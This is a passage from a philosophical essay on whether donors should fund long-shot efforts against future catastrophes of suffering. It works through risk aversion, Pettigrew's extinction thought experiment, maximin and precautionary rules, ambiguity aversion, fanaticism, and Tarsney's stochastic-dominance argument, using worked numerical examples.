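| Conservative catastrophe work, long effects | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.6 | −3.8 | 4.4 |
| Cage-free campaigns | 3.1 | 3.1 | 2.8 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| Malaria nets | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

By expected value, the risky catastrophe work does about 80 times as much good as the cage-free campaigns. Under the risk-averse rule of avoiding the worst, it does about 16 times as much. The gap shrinks because hens are probably suffering already, so their suffering is among the bad states that the rule gives extra weight.

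Under difference-making risk aversion, both kinds of catastrophe work rank below doing nothing. At the level of aversion Duffy calls moderate, a person would give up saving ten lives for certain only if the chance of saving 1,000 instead were at least 5%. Someone maximizing expected value would need just over 1%. Duffy chose 5% partly by intuition and partly from a Twitter poll, in which about a third of the risk-averse respondents wanted a chance above 5%. Even someone who requires only 3% should fund none of the catastrophe projects in the model.

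We can use the same question to calibrate the donor's attitude to risk. If r is a power of q, someone who requires 5% has an exponent of about 1.54. For them, B is still 50 times as good as A if B can't backfire, so moderate caution about failing is not enough to make B worse than A. The two tie for someone who requires about 7%, and r(q) = q² describes someone who requires 10%. But even with an exponent of 1.54, B is worse than doing nothing if it is more than about one 30,000th as likely to do harm as good. Harm must also explain the negative scores in Duffy's table, since a project that could only help or do nothing would never score below zero.

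Duffy's results show that a general preference for caution doesn't favour a single cause. Rethink Priorities' *Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* finds a similar conflict among animal charities. Avoiding the worst favours wild animals because there are so many of them, while difference-making aversion favours farmed animals, which we are more likely to succeed in helping. Duffy's results don't settle how s-risk work would fare, because many of the inputs are guesses and the report did not model s-risks. It suggests adding them in future.

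### Should an altruist care about their own difference?

Caring about the difference one makes can lead to choices that are worse for the people one is trying to help. Suppose a coming epidemic has a 50% chance of being mild and causing 10 units of suffering, and a 50% chance of being severe and causing 20. Drug 1 prevents 4 units in either case. Drug 2 prevents 15 units if the epidemic is severe but causes 5 extra if it is mild.

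| | Mild epidemic | Severe epidemic | Possible totals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drug | 10 | 20 | 10 or 20 |
| Drug 1 | 6 | 16 | 6 or 16 |
| Drug 2 | 15 | 5 | 5 or 15 |

Drug 1 leaves an even chance of 6 or 16 units of suffering, and Drug 2 an even chance of 5 or 15, so Drug 2 is better by 1 unit whether we compare the better outcomes or the worse ones. But Drug 1 is certain to reduce suffering by 4, while Drug 2 either reduces it by 15 or increases it by 5. With r(q) = q², the difference Drug 2 makes is worth −5 + 0.25 × 20 = 0, compared with 4 for Drug 1. A donor who applies the rule to the difference they make therefore chooses Drug 1, accepting a worse prospect for the patients in order to be sure of having helped.

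There are still at least two reasons to care about making a difference, but neither shows that the victims of an s-risk matter less because a particular donor is unlikely to save them. First, people often find meaning in having helped someone, and slightly lowering a risk that never materializes may not feel like helping. This reason concerns the donor's own life. Second, a donor might give up after years without visible results, in which case a safer project could do more good over their lifetime. An expected-value calculation can include this effect.

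So a donor can reasonably choose A because they want their giving to accomplish something. It is harder to argue that a donor who cares only about how much suffering there is would be making a mistake by choosing B.

### The extinction argument

Giving the worst futures extra weight may also lead us to question whether humanity should risk having a future at all. Pettigrew (2022), in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, describes four possible futures. In the two extreme ones, a population of about ten billion lasts for a billion years, living in extraordinary happiness in one and constant misery in the other. One unit of value is a year of extraordinary happiness for one person. The last column of the table shows the weights under Buchak's rule with r(q) = q¹·⁵.

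| Future | Value | Probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 0.001% | 0.0000032% |
| Long but mediocre, or shorter and happy | 10¹¹ | About 99% | About 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | About 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 0.00001% | 0.000015% |

A donor can support a Happy Future Fund, which lowers the chance of extinction by one in 100,000, or a Quiet End Foundation, which raises the chance of a peaceful, painless extinction by the same amount. Any change in the probability of extinction is offset across the other three futures in proportion to their existing probabilities. Since the long happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, the Fund raises its probability by 100 times as much. The Fund therefore adds about a billion units of expected value.

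With the exponent of 1.5, however, the miserable future gets almost five times as much weight as the happy one. The Happy Future Fund now makes the prospect about 9 million units worse, and the Quiet End Foundation makes it about 9 million units better. This result does not require extreme caution. A birdwatcher with the same attitude to risk would consider a coin toss between seeing 100 new species and seeing none about as good as seeing 35 for certain.

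Pettigrew extends the argument to people who are not risk-averse themselves. In his example, eight climbers are roped together below a dangerous stretch of mountain. Five want to go on and three want to turn back, and if the leader falls, everyone will be badly injured. Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back, because when our choices could harm others, we should give extra weight to the more cautious among them. Most people are risk-averse, and future people probably will be too. So perhaps everyone who accepts the longtermist's view of value should support the Quiet End Foundation, whatever their own attitude to risk.

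Pettigrew does not want anyone to act on this, and is undecided about what to conclude from it. Many readers will take it as evidence against the longtermist's view of value, or against judging actions by their consequences. Pettigrew wrote the paper to make people think harder about the role of risk in moral decisions.

The argument holds under some changes to the numbers. Pettigrew finds that the Quiet End Foundation comes out ahead however likely extinction already is. It also stays ahead if art, science and other achievements make the happy future up to 2.5 times as valuable with an exponent of 1.5, or up to 8 times with an exponent of 1.6. But the argument depends heavily on the probability of long misery. With an exponent of 1.5, the ranking reverses if that probability falls from one in 10 million to below about one in 24 million, and nobody can estimate it that precisely.

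A critic of B who objects to relying on tiny probabilities has a further reason to reject the argument for extinction. The Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of the miserable future by only 10⁻¹², and a probability threshold of one in a million would exclude that future, so the argument would fail.

The choice between the two charities also leaves out work on s-risks. Suppose a third charity lowers the chance of long misery by the same 10⁻¹² without making extinction more likely. Under the same rule, it is worth about 15 million units, compared with 9 million for the Quiet End Foundation, because it doesn't give up any good futures. Risk-averse longtermists who can find such a charity should fund it before they consider the Quiet End Foundation. Pettigrew notes that the original two charities could also spend part of their money on improving any surviving future. For someone with an exponent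 of 1.5, the Happy Future Fund then quickly becomes the better choice, though more risk-averse people may still favour the Quiet End Foundation.

### Whose attitude to risk?

Mogensen objects to extending the argument to everyone. Suppose Afryea and Beom-seok each have a welfare of 5. We can leave things as they are or toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other 0. Both are cautious, with r(q) = q². The coin toss is worth 0.25 × 11 = 2.75 to each, so they would both rather keep their 5. But the toss is certain to raise total welfare from 10 to 11. If we first add up everyone's welfare and then apply a shared attitude to risk, as Pettigrew does, we toss the coin against the wishes of both.

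Pettigrew replies to this type of case that any plausible decision theory will choose the option that is certain to produce more total welfare. Mogensen agrees that a utilitarian may toss the coin, but denies that they can claim to do so out of respect for other people's attitudes to risk. Respecting those attitudes would mean first working out how good each option is for each person, given that person's own attitude, and then combining the results.

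That method is hard to apply to the far future, because who will exist depends on what we do. Mogensen argues that someone who might never be born has no level of welfare in the futures where they don't exist, so we can't calculate what a gamble is worth to them. Attempts to get around this produce odd results. In one example, adding a person whose life is worth living to one possible outcome, and changing nothing else, makes the gamble worse.

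Mogensen's objection is a good reason to doubt that other people's caution obliges a risk-neutral donor to favour extinction. It doesn't help donors who are themselves risk-averse and accept the longtermist's view of value. To avoid favouring extinction, they need to change the probabilities, find better ways to prevent misery, or give up Buchak's rule for moral choices.

### Rules that ignore probability

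Maximin, the most cautious rule, favors the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. It gives the donor no reason to fund B, because the catastrophe remains possible whichever option they choose, and lowering its probability from 1% to 0.999999% does not make it less bad. Funding A at least reduces the suffering in that outcome by 10⁶ units. Under maximin, prevention has value only if it makes the catastrophe impossible or less severe.

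A donor who follows maximin can also be exploited with threats. If a stranger says "Pay me, or I will create 10⁴² units of suffering", the worst outcome of refusing includes those units, whether the chance that the stranger would carry out the threat is 10⁻³⁰ or 10⁻³⁰⁰. The donor must pay, unless they can imagine another stranger who would create as much suffering if they paid. In that case, both choices have the same worst outcome, and maximin doesn't favor either.

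Precautionary rules, which put avoiding disaster ahead of other aims, can forbid every option if they disregard probability. Rendall (2017), in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk*, compares this problem to the objection that Pascal's wager overlooks other possible gods. High carbon emissions could cause a climate catastrophe, but cutting emissions could conceivably lead to a depression, militarist governments and nuclear war. If the mere possibility of catastrophe rules out an action, both are ruled out. Rendall replies that even the devastation of the planet would be a finite loss, so probabilities still matter, and high emissions are much more likely to cause disaster than low ones.

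Rendall uses this reasoning to defend the philosopher Hans Jonas's principle that we should give well-grounded fears of apocalypse priority over equally well-grounded hopes. Rendall reads it as a practical rule that usually leads to better results than calculating each case separately. Rendall would apply it only to a few dangers with a well-understood cause, such as climate change and nuclear war, because otherwise we would have to worry about whether television broadcasts might attract hostile aliens. Rendall finds that question absurd at first sight but does not dismiss it, since scientists once reasonably considered whether an atomic bomb might set fire to the atmosphere.

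Jonas's principle excludes the mugger, who offers no grounds for fear. It is less clear whether the principle includes s-risks, because there is so little evidence for permanent lock-in. Buchak's *Weighing the risks of climate change* offers a more flexible alternative to precautionary rules, in which the worst consequences get more weight but the better ones still count. This alternative therefore takes into account what precaution sacrifices, which for a donor who funds B is mainly the 10⁶ units of suffering that A would have relieved.

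### When the probabilities are unknown

Buchak's rule requires a definite probability for each outcome, which nobody has for s-risks. An ambiguity-averse donor can instead calculate an option's expected value twice, using the most pessimistic and then the most optimistic probabilities they find believable, and give the pessimistic result more weight. For example, the donor might think the chance of an s-risk is between 0% and 2%, and give the pessimistic result three quarters of the weight.

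The effect on B depends on whether we are pessimistic about the state of the world or about the difference the donor makes. In both cases, the pessimistic assumption gets three quarters of the weight. If we are pessimistic about the world, we assume an s-risk has a 2% chance. Lowering that chance by one part in a million prevents 2 × 10¹² units in expectation. Three quarters of that is 1.5 × 10¹² units, so pessimism raises B's value by half. If we are pessimistic about the donor's difference, we assume no s-risk is coming, so B achieves nothing. Only the optimistic quarter of the weight counts in B's favour, which halves its value to 5 × 10¹¹ units.

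B beats A either way, because a wide range of probabilities lowers B's value only slightly as long as B can only help. The donor's choice changes if they are unsure whether B helps or harms. Suppose the most pessimistic estimate is that B raises the chance of catastrophe by 10⁻⁸, and the most optimistic is that B lowers it by 3 × 10⁻⁸. The midpoint is still a reduction of 10⁻⁸, but the weighted value is 0.75 × (−10¹²) + 0.25 × (3 × 10¹²) = 0, so A is better. Similarly, in Duffy's results, the risky catastrophe work has negative value under strong ambiguity aversion, while the conservative work, which is less likely to backfire, remains far better than malaria nets.

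*Risk Aversion in Wild Animal Welfare* also finds that ambiguity aversion favours basic research. Before funding particular efforts against s-risks, a donor who dislikes unknown probabilities may therefore want to pay for studies of whether those efforts would help or backfire.

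## Whether fanaticism is a reason to reject the argument

Some versions of the case for option B depend on a fanatical gamble. Suppose the catastrophe would last about 100 centuries, B is nearly as likely to backfire as to help, and catastrophes vary enormously in severity (σ = 5 in the lognormal model). B then beats A only because of the worst millionth of catastrophes. Choosing B in this case is a mistake only if fanaticism is a mistake. It is hard to show that fanaticism is a mistake, because every known way of avoiding it has strange consequences of its own.

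### A ladder of good deals

Beckstead and Thomas imagine someone on their deathbed who holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. This seems an excellent trade, so the person accepts it, then accepts 100 years with probability 0.999², and so on. After 50,000 trades, the ticket is for 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in 10²¹ of working, and the person dies shortly afterwards.

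The same thing can happen to a donor who wants to prevent suffering. They start with option A, which prevents 10⁶ units for certain. Each new deal prevents ten times as much suffering as the last but is 0.1% less likely to work. After n deals the probability is 0.999ⁿ, which reaches one in a million when

n = ln(10⁻⁶) / ln(0.999) ≈ 13,800.

By accepting about 13,800 good offers in a row, the donor has exchanged certain relief for a gamble that almost always achieves nothing. There are three ways to respond:

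- Recklessness: every deal is an improvement, so the last is better than the first. This is fanaticism.
- Timidity: at least one deal is not an improvement, so a tiny fall in probability can sometimes outweigh any increase in what is at stake.
- Giving up transitivity: each deal is better than the one before, but the last is not better than the first.

A donor who accepts every deal on the ladder does not have to choose B. When the probability has fallen to 10⁻⁸, after about 18,400 deals, the ladder offers about 10¹⁸⁴⁰⁰ units, whereas B offers 10²⁰. If we divide the move from A to B into steps that each lower the probability by 0.1%, each step increases the suffering prevented by only about 0.18%. A donor could accept a 0.1% risk to prevent ten times as much suffering but refuse the same risk to prevent 0.18% more.

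So a successful defence of fanaticism would show that some finite stake is large enough to justify acting on a 10⁻⁸ chance, but not that 10²⁰ units is large enough. The donor needs expected value theory or some other argument to show that 10²⁰ is enough.

### Refusing a deal

Timidity is hard to defend, even if it may look sensible. Suppose a raffle has a 10% chance of starting a machine that saves 1,000 lives. A timid person might think this at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any larger number. An engineer then redesigns the machine to save 10,000 lives, except that in 1% of the cases in which it starts, it saves only 999. This is surely an improvement. The next design saves 100,000 lives, or 998 in those rare cases. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ lives and otherwise saves nobody. If each redesign was an improvement, the final machine is better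 than the first, and the timid person was wrong.

Ignoring probabilities below a threshold leads to an especially sharp form of timidity. If the chance of sparing 10⁸⁰ people a year of suffering is just below the threshold, it counts for less than a chance just above the threshold of sparing one person an hour of suffering.

Tarsney proves a more general result: people who always prefer a sure improvement to a small enough shift in probability, however much is at stake, can prefer every step in a series that is certain to leave them worse off. Suppose a government treats one in a million as small enough, and one of a million equally likely numbers will be drawn. The government adopts a policy that relieves one unit of suffering for certain but causes an extra 1,000,001 units if the number 1 is drawn. It then adopts a similar policy for the number 2, and so on. After a million policies, it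 has relieved 1,000,000 units and caused 1,000,001, whichever number is drawn.

To avoid fanaticism in all such cases, the government must therefore accept circular preferences, unless it denies either that a better outcome for certain is preferable to a worse one or that every outcome could be worse. Tarsney does not rule out circular preferences entirely, since a person who ignores probability shifts below 10⁻¹⁵ could go through 10¹⁵ steps before completing a circle. In a talk about the devil's deals, Thomas mentions that some philosophers, most famously Larry Temkin and Stuart Rachels, reject transitivity in similar cases.

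Tarsney prefers a middle position, on which rationality permits fanaticism but doesn't require it. Someone may have no preference between a sure relief and a long shot, and may choose either, as long as they treat their earlier choices as binding when they make later ones. The government could then adopt many of the policies but would have to stop before the last one. On this view, a donor can reasonably fund either A or B, and a choice isn't irrational just because it is fanatical.

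### Scale, Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson goes further and defends fanaticism itself. His first argument is a version of the devil's ladder, and he admits that an opponent can refuse one of the deals. His other arguments try to show what goes wrong if they refuse.

One of them concerns scale. Suppose some tiny chance of a reward is never better than a sure gain v, however large the reward. If the same chance can be better than some smaller sure gain, the ranking depends on the size of the amounts even when the options have the same structure. For example, with a ceiling on disvalue at k = 10¹², A is worth 10⁻⁶ and B is worth 10⁻⁸, so A ranks higher. If we divide all the amounts of suffering by 1,000, A is worth 10⁻⁹ and B is still worth 10⁻⁸, so B ranks higher. If the tiny chance is never better than any sure gain, however small, there must be two probabilities, as close together as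 we like, such that no reward at the lower one is better than a trivial reward at the higher one.

Wilkinson finds both results absurd. But the objection to the first depends on the assumption that each extra unit of value matters as much as the last. Anyone who accepts a ceiling already rejects this, so they have little reason to be troubled by the reversal.

Another argument is that refusing long shots can make a donor's choices depend on events that nobody can change. Suppose a donor prefers a sure gain to a long shot. Neither option affects ancient Egypt, but if the donor's ranking depends on how good or bad life was there, they would need to study Egyptology before giving to charity. Some formulas for a ceiling on value have this consequence.

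Even if the donor avoids this problem by adopting a rule on which known facts about ancient Egypt make no difference, their choice still depends on how uncertain they are about Egypt. Nobody knows exactly how much happiness and suffering it contained. Wilkinson shows that for some ways of being uncertain about this, the long shot is at least as likely as the sure gain to reach any given total of value in the world, and more likely to reach some totals. It is then very hard to deny that the long shot is better.

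Wilkinson then imagines that the uncertainty is about the ancient Indus Valley, and that years of excavation could remove it. The donor knows they will conclude that the long shot is no better than the sure gain, whatever the archaeologists find. Yet until the excavation ends, the donor must rank the long shot higher. Wilkinson thinks ignoring a conclusion you know you will reach is more absurd than being a fanatic.

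He also doubts that we should put much trust in our intuitions about tiny probabilities. In one study, many people considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. In another, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence whether its false-positive rate was 1 in 100 or 1 in a million. These findings show that people handle small probabilities badly, but not which way we err when the probability is 10⁻³⁰ and the stakes are unimaginably large.

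Monton objects that we only live once, so we can't expect gambles with tiny odds to succeed over time. Wilkinson replies that many people make moral decisions, and that if enough of them take such gambles, some of the gambles will succeed. This reply is less convincing for s-risks, because thousands of donors may all be trying to prevent the same catastrophe.

### Accepting fanaticism

Fanatics also have to give up some attractive principles. According to fanaticism, for any amount of suffering x₀, there is a larger amount x₁ such that a 1/2 chance of preventing x₁ is better than preventing x₀ for certain. There is also an x₂ such that a 1/4 chance of preventing x₂ is better than preventing x₁ for certain, and so on. Suppose a gamble prevents x₁ with probability 1/2, x₂ with probability 1/4, and in general xₙ with probability 1/2ⁿ.

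This gamble is at least as good as a 1/2ⁿ chance of preventing xₙ and otherwise preventing nothing, which is better than preventing xₙ₋₁ for certain. This is true for every n, so the gamble is better than each of its possible results, all of which are finite. Someone who holds the gamble knows that, once they learn the result, they will wish they could exchange it for a fresh copy of the gamble.

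This is much like the foreseeable change of mind that Wilkinson criticises in the Indus Valley case. Russell argues that the general principle behind that case is inconsistent with fanaticism, though a more restricted version can still support fanaticism.

Russell and Isaacs (2021), in *Infinite Prospects*, use gambles of this kind to argue for limits on utility. One relevant principle extends Independence to gambles with infinitely many outcomes. Roughly, replacing every possible prize with something better should make the whole gamble better. But suppose we replace each prize in the gamble above with a copy of the gamble itself. Every replacement is an improvement, yet we end up with the same gamble we started with.

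Tarsney explains that their arguments don't strictly require a ceiling on all value, since they also allow lexical views that limit utility within each level. Fanaticism also isn't simply contradictory. Tarsney cites Zachary Goodsell, who constructed a consistent decision theory that has no limits on utility and keeps many of the standard principles, but not the extended version of Independence.

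Fanaticism also faces a problem with infinite stakes. If, for any sure relief, a tiny chance of preventing some vast but finite amount of suffering is better, then the same chance of preventing infinite suffering must be better too. A fanatic should therefore prefer any chance of preventing infinite suffering to any finite relief. Beckstead and Thomas call the equivalent attitude to infinite goods "infinity obsession". It is more extreme than ordinary fanaticism. A fanatic can be persuaded to give up a finite long shot by strong evidence that it will fail, but someone obsessed with infinity will give up only if failure is certain.

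Beckstead and Thomas imagine that our descendants have reached the limits of technology and are almost sure that infinite value is impossible. They could build a utopia, but they spend nearly all their resources on research into infinite value, even as they become more confident that it will fail. Even when this attitude leads to sensible choices, the reasons are odd. The main reason not to smoke would be that you might live long enough for someone to discover how to give people infinite value, and the misery of lung cancer would hardly matter.

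The arithmetic about 10²⁰ units would then be irrelevant to the donor, and all that would matter is whether A or B is more likely to prevent infinite suffering. Perhaps we can assume that such remote chances cancel out when we choose between cake and ice cream, but that is harder to believe when the choice is between a medical charity and a project meant to influence the whole future. The donor might argue that B would still be the better choice because a civilization that avoids s-risks will also be better at preventing infinite suffering, but that is another speculative claim about the far future.

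It may also be difficult to avoid fanaticism by giving it only a small chance of being true. Suppose a donor is unsure which moral theory is correct, ranks gambles by expected utility, and always follows the theories when they agree. Beckstead and Thomas show that the donor's overall utility must then be a weighted sum of the utilities in each theory:

u = α₁u₁ + α₂u₂ + … + αₙuₙ,

where every weight is positive. If even one theory puts no upper limit on value, the sum has no upper limit either, and the donor is a fanatic. To escape, they would need another way of handling moral uncertainty, such as acting on whichever theory they find most plausible.

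The newest theories of infinite and undefined expected values, Ord's (2025) and Wilkinson's (2026), are both fanatical, so they have not removed the problem. Ord suspects that the answer lies in limits on what morality can demand. If so, B could be better than A without anyone being obliged to fund it, but someone who wants to do the most good would still choose B.

### Long shots that win at every level

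In *Exceeding Expectations*, Tarsney (2018) tries to justify ordinary gambles without requiring anyone to accept extreme ones. The argument relies on stochastic dominance. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level of value and more likely to reach some level. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a fair coin lands tails dominates one that pays $1 if it lands heads. Almost every decision theory, including Buchak's, forbids choosing a dominated option. In the earlier epidemic example, the drug that left 5 or 15 units of suffering dominated the one that left 6 or 16.

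On its own, this principle settles very little. It doesn't even require us to prefer a 50% chance of saving 1,000 people to a 51% chance of saving ten, because the second option gives a slightly higher chance of saving at least ten. Tarsney points out that the principle rules out much more once we account for how little we know about the rest of the universe.

Suppose you can do nothing, or take a gamble with an even chance of saving two lives or causing one death. Let x be any level of total value in the world, measured in lives. Winning the gamble raises the total to x or above if the value of everything else is between x − 2 and x. Losing lowers it below x if the value of everything else is between x and x + 1. When you are very unsure about the total, all these values are about equally likely. The first range is twice as wide as the second, so the gamble raises the chance of reaching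 x. This is true for every x, so the gamble dominates doing nothing even if we don't assume that expected value is what matters.

Even a little uncertainty about the rest of the world's value can bring stochastic dominance close to expected value theory. In one of Tarsney's models, a person is 95% confident that this value lies within a range worth 1,000 lives. A gamble with a 50% chance of causing one death then stochastically dominates inaction if it has at least a 25.2% chance of saving two people, while expected value theory requires just over 25%. Dominance is stricter than expected value theory about long shots. If the gamble could save 2,000 people instead of two, dominance would require a 0.30% chance and expected value theory only 0.025%.

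Suppose we are choosing between a sure gain of s and a long shot that pays off with probability p. Let R be the width of the range that contains the middle half of our probability distribution for the value of everything else. The sure gain raises total value to level x if everything else falls short of x by less than s, and for levels near the middle of the range, the chance of this is roughly s/R. The long shot can't raise the chance of reaching any level by more than p. So if p is below about s/R, the long shot can't dominate the sure gain, however large its prize. A later version of *Exceeding Expectations* estimates that this cut-off is usually accurate to within a factor of about two.

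Option A gives s = 10⁶. The table shows the results for B and C, assuming that neither can do harm and that one unit of R is worth one person-year of severe suffering.

| Uncertainty about everything else (R) | Approximate cut-off | B (10⁻⁸) | C (10⁻³⁰) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹² | 10⁻⁶ | Optional | Optional |
| 10¹⁴ | 10⁻⁸ | Borderline | Optional |
| 10²⁰ | 10⁻¹⁴ | Better than A | Optional |
| 10³⁶ | 10⁻³⁰ | Better than A | Borderline |

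An R of 10¹⁴ is only ten times the upper figure for all human suffering to date. Anyone who is unsure whether insects feel pain, or whether other planets have life, is probably more uncertain than that. The observable universe alone contains between 200 billion and a few trillion galaxies. The donor therefore has a good reason to choose B over A without accepting fanaticism. This reason applies even to people who think value has an upper limit, provided they think more value is always better.

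For C to be better than A, the donor's uncertainty would have to be about 10²² times larger. This is conceivable, because nobody knows how big the universe is beyond the part we can see, but it would need some defence. Below the cut-off, paying the mugger is still permitted if it has the higher expected value. But the mugger can no longer make refusal irrational by promising more, because the size of the prize doesn't affect the cut-off.

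The case for B is weaker if B can backfire. Suppose it has a 51% chance of helping and a 49% chance of doing equal harm. Then, for levels of value well below the middle of the range, the harm matters more than the help unless the donor's uncertainty is much larger than the catastrophe. In the type of distribution Tarsney uses, R has to be at least about 35 times as large as the catastrophe, or 3.5 × 10²¹ units. The donor might be that uncertain, but B no longer dominates A as easily as it does in the table.

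The argument also assumes that the value of everything else is independent of what the donor's options achieve, which may not be true of s-risks. For example, if digital minds can suffer, there may be both more suffering elsewhere in the universe and more at stake in B.

Tarsney proposes stochastic dominance as a complete theory of rational choice, on which an option is permissible if no other option dominates it. Sempere (2022) raises a different objection in *Infinite Ethics 101*, finding it absurd not to rank two options whenever neither dominates the other. Sempere would use the principle only as a backup when expected values fail. The donor can accept this criticism and still use the argument for B, because that argument requires only that we never choose a dominated option.

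Tarsney and Wilkinson rely on the same mathematics but draw different conclusions from it. Wilkinson considers it absurd that uncertainty about ancient Egypt should affect how we rank a long shot, while Tarsney accepts that uncertainty about distant events can change what we rationally ought to do. If Wilkinson is right, the donor can't use this argument to justify funding B and also reject fanaticism.

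### Is suffering a special case?

Beckstead and Thomas think their arguments count especially heavily against timidity about suffering. Many utilitarians think that each further unit of suffering is equally bad, and some prioritarians think that more suffering in the same life becomes more urgent. There is some case for a limit on the value of happiness, since a person who lived for billions of years might get bored. A ceiling on badness also encourages reckless gambles, which seem even less reasonable than being too cautious when every option is good.

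On the other hand, fanaticism about suffering leads to the same paradoxes as fanaticism about happiness. Some gambles are worse than any amount of suffering they could cause, just as some are better than any reward they could bring. Fanatics about suffering are also vulnerable to threats. If a mugger falsely promises to create happiness, the victim loses only a wallet. But someone who makes threats may carry out a few of them to be believed, so people known to give in could bring about some of the suffering they fear.

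Combining fanaticism about suffering with a limit on the value of happiness creates another problem. Suppose no amount of happiness can be worth more than 10¹⁵ units. A 10⁻³⁰ chance of 10⁴⁶ units of suffering has an expected badness of 10¹⁶ units, so it would outweigh any possible utopia. This view gives every amount of suffering a finite weight, but in such cases it is almost as demanding as a lexical view.

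Tarsney's argument from dominance also works less well for a donor who counts only suffering. If happiness matters too, there is always a better possible world, but total suffering can't fall below zero, and we know the universe contains at least some minimum amount. Option A removes 10⁶ units from what the total would otherwise have been, so it creates a slight chance that the total will be lower than that minimum. Option B does not, because it only prevents a catastrophe that would have added to the total. A is therefore more likely to produce the very lowest totals, so B doesn't dominate it, however uncertain the donor is. The argument was supposed to work without ignoring small chances, so the donor can't dismiss this one as too small to matter.
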